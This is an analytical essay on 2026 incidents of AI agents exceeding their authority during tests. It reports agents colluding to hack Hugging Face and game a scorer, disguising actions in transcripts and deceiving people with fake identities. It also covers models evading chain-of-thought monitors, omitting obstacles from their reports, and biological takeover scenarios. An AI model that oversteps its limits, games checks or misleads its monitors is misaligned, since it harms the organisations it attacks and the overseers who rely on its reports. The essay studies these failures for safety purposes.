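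OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in which they had to exploit a particular flaw. The exercises' designers estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve that way. Many agents with impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

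The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers, but they assumed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

#### What the attack adds to the argument

The attack shows that an agent can have a reason to overstep without being hostile towards people. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

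It also shows that tests that measure one agent at a time may understate what a thousand copies can do together. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

OpenAI had several chances to correct the problem. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI investigated an outage that the agents had caused, paused a number of tests and replaced the software the agents used to communicate. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Replacing the software hadn't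 removed their tendency to look for a way to communicate.

The attack didn't last long. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. That suggests the agents had no lasting access to Hugging Face's systems. But their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

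Operators rely on records of what agents did, but about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised. The disguised actions the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not people. Even so, a technique for fooling the scorer could also mislead an engineer who reads the same transcript.

#### Limits of the investigation

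The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, but the rest were copies of Sol. Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that Sol might have described the agents too favourably or even deliberately misled the investigators, although they found no case where it lied.

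OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Without that information, nobody can say how likely the misbehaviour is to recur.

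### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in its own tests. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
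|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

According to Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if every run were independent. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One unusual run could therefore have led to several others.

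In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This is good evidence that operators could still stop these agents once they noticed them, but the three-day delay gives little reason to think they would notice quickly. The incident also shows that an agent's actions can have effects after it stops running, since it can leave something for the next agent.

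Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth incident. Anthropic says that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated search had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

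Such cases seem to be rare, at four in 9.2 million, or one in 2.3 million, but that rate is reliable only if Claude would recognise them. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's assessment contradicts its July explanation and describes a monitor that was persuaded by the model's reasoning. A reviewer that accepts an agent's account of its own behaviour could likewise miss other incidents.

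In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### Whether greater skill brings more overreach

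AISI used information from earlier incidents to test how often OpenAI's models would carry out a complete supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that others rely on. The tests ran in a simulation that couldn't affect real systems. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, and the targets were outside their assignment. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

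The percentages are consistent with 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the rate probably rose from one model to the next, at least in this simulation.

Astra's higher rate could still come from attempting more attacks, completing a larger share of those it attempted, or both. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra could have reached 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts, and Sol 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. In that case Astra, the newer model, would be just as likely as Sol to attempt an attack but much better at completing one. AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, such as using fake identities to deceive developers. This suggests that Astra also tried more often, but some of these activities require skill too.

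Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, because a person might have said no, but it doesn't protect anyone if an agent can interpret a vague answer as consent.

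Greater skill could make overreach more or less frequent. A more capable agent can find routes that a weaker one would miss, including forbidden ones. But it can also finish more tasks in the intended way, so it should have less reason to cheat. That advantage disappears when a task is impossible, which may help explain why several of the incidents involved impossible tasks.

OpenAI's tests seem to contradict AISI's. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Astra misbehaves less often than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. Astra can avoid revealing a forbidden plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Both sets of results can be right if Astra behaves better in ordinary work and worse in difficult hacking exercises.

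There is therefore stronger evidence that skill makes overreach more effective than that it makes overreach more common. How often a model oversteps also depends on its training, its task and its estimate of what its operators want. But a developer can't rely on overreach becoming less frequent as fast as skill grows. If a new model oversteps half as often but succeeds four times as often when it does, it completes twice as many unauthorised attacks.

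Developers also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it afterwards. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

### Objections and replies

Many of these tests were badly configured. Anthropic's testers had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, many of OpenAI's exercises were impossible, and some of AISI's prompts misled agents into thinking they had to leave the permitted area to succeed. An agent given contradictory instructions has to break one of them, so overstepping in such a test doesn't show that it would overstep in normal work.

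This objection explains some of the behaviour but not all of it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and exceeded its limits anyway. Configuration mistakes also happen outside tests. If an agent stays within its limits only when every setting and instruction is right, its operators will sooner or later make a mistake that allows it to exceed them.

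Another objection is that the agents had been told to hack. In its exercise, AISI asked them to act as security experts and break into three simulated environments, and it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. A model has far less reason to attack anything when it is writing letters or sorting invoices, and the incidents can't be used to estimate how often it would do so.

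OpenAI says AISI's prompt specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that weren't. But AISI admits that it hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet to reach outside targets or to deceive people. To address this, the institute changed the prompt in the later simulation to limit the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

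An agent may also behave differently because it suspects that its environment is simulated. AISI sees this as the main limitation of its simulation. Astra often considered that possibility, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. Transformer points out that this is only partly reassuring because, according to AISI, models from other developers in earlier incidents had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they took out-of-scope actions in the real world.

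#### Whether short-lived aims are enough

The most important objection is that none of the incidents shows an AI system pursuing a goal of its own for months, hiding it from its developers and preparing to resist them. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. If the test had ended, or if they had known that their answers would pass, they would have lost most of their reason to attack. Such an agent is dangerous because it carries out its assigned task carelessly, and its operators can change that task.

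Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish in a way its owner never intended, and can do damage without any ambition of its own. On this view, an agent that will do almost anything to finish its current task can cause serious harm before anyone changes the task, and the harm to its victims is no less serious because its aim was temporary.

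Agents can also continue a project after the agent that started it hands it over. In the Hugging Face attack, the agent that set up the message board gave its notes to another with a larger budget, which then organised much of the group's work. Carrying a goal from one assignment to the next would go much further, and the investigators didn't examine whether the agents could or would do that.

The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the incidents show AI systems seeking power, but a weak reason to doubt that they show a real failure of control. One of the investigators, giving a personal judgement on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. The incidents establish that the problem exists, but they can't establish how much warning will come before a more serious failure.

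### Where biology comes in

Some writers think an AI system that escaped control could use biological means against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, described one route in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The system orders proteins from commercial laboratories, then gets someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The mixture produces microscopic machines that can copy themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems use engineered diseases after robots have taken over much of the economy. Because such machines and diseases would multiply by themselves, the system would need physical help mainly at the beginning.

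The largest difference between a biological attack and hacking is the need for physical help. An AI agent can break into a computer entirely over a network, but to handle biological material it would need willing accomplices, people it had deceived, or a largely automated laboratory. It would also have to complete the same steps as a human attacker, any of which could fail.

Existing evidence supports only parts of this scenario. Models have outscored experts on many written biology questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol on a laboratory robot. AISI's incident shows that agents may try to deceive real people to get something done. But the person in that case only had to approve some code, and refused. Persuading someone to do months of difficult laboratory work would be much harder, and the helper would have many chances to become suspicious or make a mistake. None of the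 incidents described above involved biological work.

A system would also need a reason to harm people on a large scale, and biology scores don't measure whether it has one. A disease would not have helped the Hugging Face agents achieve their aim. People who take the scenario seriously reply that a very capable system might see humans as an obstacle to almost any goal, since humans can switch it off. Sceptics answer that this assumes the system has lasting, far-reaching aims, for which there is little evidence.

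The system might also depend on its victims, since people currently provide the electricity, repairs and replacement parts that computers need. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report, lists the ability to survive without human maintenance among what an AI system would need to cause human extinction. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. But an attack could be catastrophic without causing extinction, and a badly designed system might not account for its dependence on people.

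For now, expert-level biology adds much less to the risk of losing control of AI than expert-level hacking. Hacking weakens the controls on AI, and agents have already hacked without permission. Expertise in biology would matter only after those controls had failed, and even then an AI would need physical help to use it. The difference would shrink if laboratories became more automated. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches its Critical level in biology, which includes completing the laboratory process without people. It still rates GPT-6.2 Astra one level lower, at High.

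### Pauses in training and a model held back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen isolation, limit network connections and expand monitoring. It also began requiring an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before employees could use models like Astra. OpenAI says a model that fails can't be deployed inside the company.

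Despite these changes, in September an agent in training got web access from an environment that was supposed to have none and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The agent seems to have done little damage, but it got past controls that OpenAI had just strengthened, so the incident is stronger evidence against those controls than the July attack was.

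OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Cutting off the internet is more robust than fixing individual flaws, because an agent can't misuse a connection it doesn't have. But it doesn't isolate agents completely, since OpenAI's own test agents found ways to escape the virtual machines that separated them from the computers they ran on, and found a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

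NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that the publicly described incidents are a small part of the total, though much of the activity may have been minor.

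Keeping training offline doesn't contain a model after release, when customers connect agents to the internet, and tests before release can't fully make up for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of agents, but that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by employees. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them continuously, and repeatedly deciding whether to continue.

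In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision was unusual because the problem was the model's behavior, which greater ability would have made more dangerous.

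OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That is a modest standard, because AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra complete unrequested attacks in more than a quarter of simulated runs. The new model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault.

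GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both make a good alignment score less informative, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't think it's being tested. thezvi argues that developers are losing ground if scores stay similar while the tests become easier to recognise. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm that, or to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is safer. OpenAI has responded by expanding its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthening containment during training and testing. It therefore still depends on computer security, which its models are getting better at defeating.
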